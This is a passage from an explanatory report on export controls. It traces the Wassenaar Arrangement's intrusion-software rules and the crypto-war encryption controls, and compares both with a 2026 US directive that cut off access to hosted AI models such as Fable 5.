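
### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement whose members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control them through their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade or defeat a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. European companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

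The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, so a dissident could carry an infected phone across a border without breaking the law. The control on technical knowledge caused most of the trouble, because a researcher who explains how to exploit a flaw gives much the same knowledge to a spyware company as to the company that has to fix the flaw.

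In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for tools that used previously unknown flaws. Officials said they did not intend to restrict research on flaws, but the draft covered information about developing exploits, which researchers often include in a report to prove that a flaw is real. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need tens of thousands of licences. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rules applied.

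Commerce abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, recounted for Luta Security that she served in the American group of technical experts that worked on the change for years. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. A new US rule that took effect in March 2022 allows most exports of security tools without a licence, but still requires one for embargoed countries and for many sales to countries such as China and Russia.

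There is little evidence that the controls shrank the spyware trade, but they gave governments some power over individual companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek approval for each sale outside the European Union. The FinFisher group, which had sold the spyware first marketed by Gamma, had already gone out of business when German prosecutors charged four of its former managers in 2023 with exporting the spyware to Turkey without a licence.

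But buyers turned to other suppliers. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or phone-searching tools between 2011 and 2023, 56 of them from firms based in or connected to Israel. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, though it copies the group's lists into its own law. Its defence ministry approved exports of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Export licensing protects dissidents only if the government issuing the licences wants to protect them. Nobody knows how large the trade would have become without the controls.

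### Similarities to the June directive

In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a warning that the shirt was a munition. Kahn reported that Moussouris proposed a new version in June 2026 with "fix this code" on the front. Other sources also compared restrictions on AI to the earlier controls on encryption, including LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), which refers to "Ghosts of the Crypto Wars".

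All three controls covered dual-use technology, but encryption mainly protects the person using it, and the NSA complained that it could no longer read their messages. A model like Fable 5 can also help its user attack someone else, which makes the intrusion software rules the closer precedent.

All three also made it harder to work with foreign colleagues. The encryption rules left an office in China poorly protected, the Wassenaar text risked slowing reports of flaws across borders, and the June directive barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from the models. Defenders waited four years for an exemption from the Wassenaar text. In 2026 the approved organisations and their foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after only two weeks, but officials could have written that exemption into the first letter.

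The 2015 draft rule did less harm than it might have because the Commerce Department published it for comment before it took effect. The June letter went to one company and applied immediately, so security researchers could object only after the models were offline. A government that needs to act within hours cannot hold a long consultation, but it could ask a few outside defenders to read an order before sending it, and set a date for the order to expire.

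The Netscape download also closely resembles the June shutdown. In both cases, a company could not easily separate Americans from foreigners, so a rule aimed at foreigners reduced what Americans got.

Foreign substitutes existed in the 1990s too, and the controls still slowed the spread of encryption. That supports the case for restriction, but it may not apply to hacking. The NSA benefited when millions of ordinary people did not bother to install a separate encryption program. Attackers are more motivated and will put up with an inconvenient tool if it works. Moussouris wrote in July that cutting off Anthropic's models had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. She may be right, but an 18-day shutdown was too short to test the effect of a longer restriction.

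In 1996, American law required officials to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere when restricting exports of goods on the Commerce Department's list. Officials could ignore the question for goods on the weapons list, which included strong encryption. The government has not published an assessment of whether foreigners could get an equivalent to Fable 5 elsewhere.

### What is different about a hosted model

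Critics who cite the 1990s to argue that software controls are unenforceable are wrong about hosted models. Federal prosecutors could not recall the encryption program PGP, but Fable 5, a hosted model, went offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter.

A hosted model is also much harder to reproduce than encryption software was. Back's three lines of code fitted on a shirt, and one programmer could write PGP from published mathematics. Building a rival to Fable 5 takes a large data centre and a skilled research team, or a great many of Fable 5's answers to train on. Restrictions are therefore more likely to delay the spread of such models than they were to delay the spread of encryption.

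Delay also helps in a different way with AI models than it did with encryption. Each month that foreign governments sent unencrypted messages gave the NSA more intelligence, even if nobody in America did anything else. Keeping a model from attackers for a month improves security only if defenders use that month to repair software.

Hosted AI models also differ from exported encryption in how well their use can be monitored, which partly favours leaving access open. The NSA valued export reviews because they revealed who was buying encryption, but it learned little about how people used a product once it had left the country. The provider of a hosted model can keep monitoring use. McNamara's argument for keeping a source of information therefore supports serving some doubtful customers under supervision, since a total ban would end that supervision.

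FREAK and Logjam exploited export-grade modes that survived on thousands of servers whose owners had forgotten them. This is less likely to recur with a hosted model, because Anthropic can remove an outdated classifier from its service in one step. Code that programmers write with a deliberately weakened model is a closer equivalent. If the model leaves a flaw in that code, the flaw will stay in the finished product after the company lifts the restriction.

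Bernstein's case would offer Anthropic's customers little help, because he wanted to publish a program he had written and they want to use a service whose code they never see. His argument would matter more if the government tried to stop a developer from releasing model weights, though it is unclear whether a judge would consider the weights speech, since they are billions of numbers that no person can read.

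Published weights would also recreate the practical problem the government had with PGP. The National Research Council's committee warned in 1996 that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and the same is true of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
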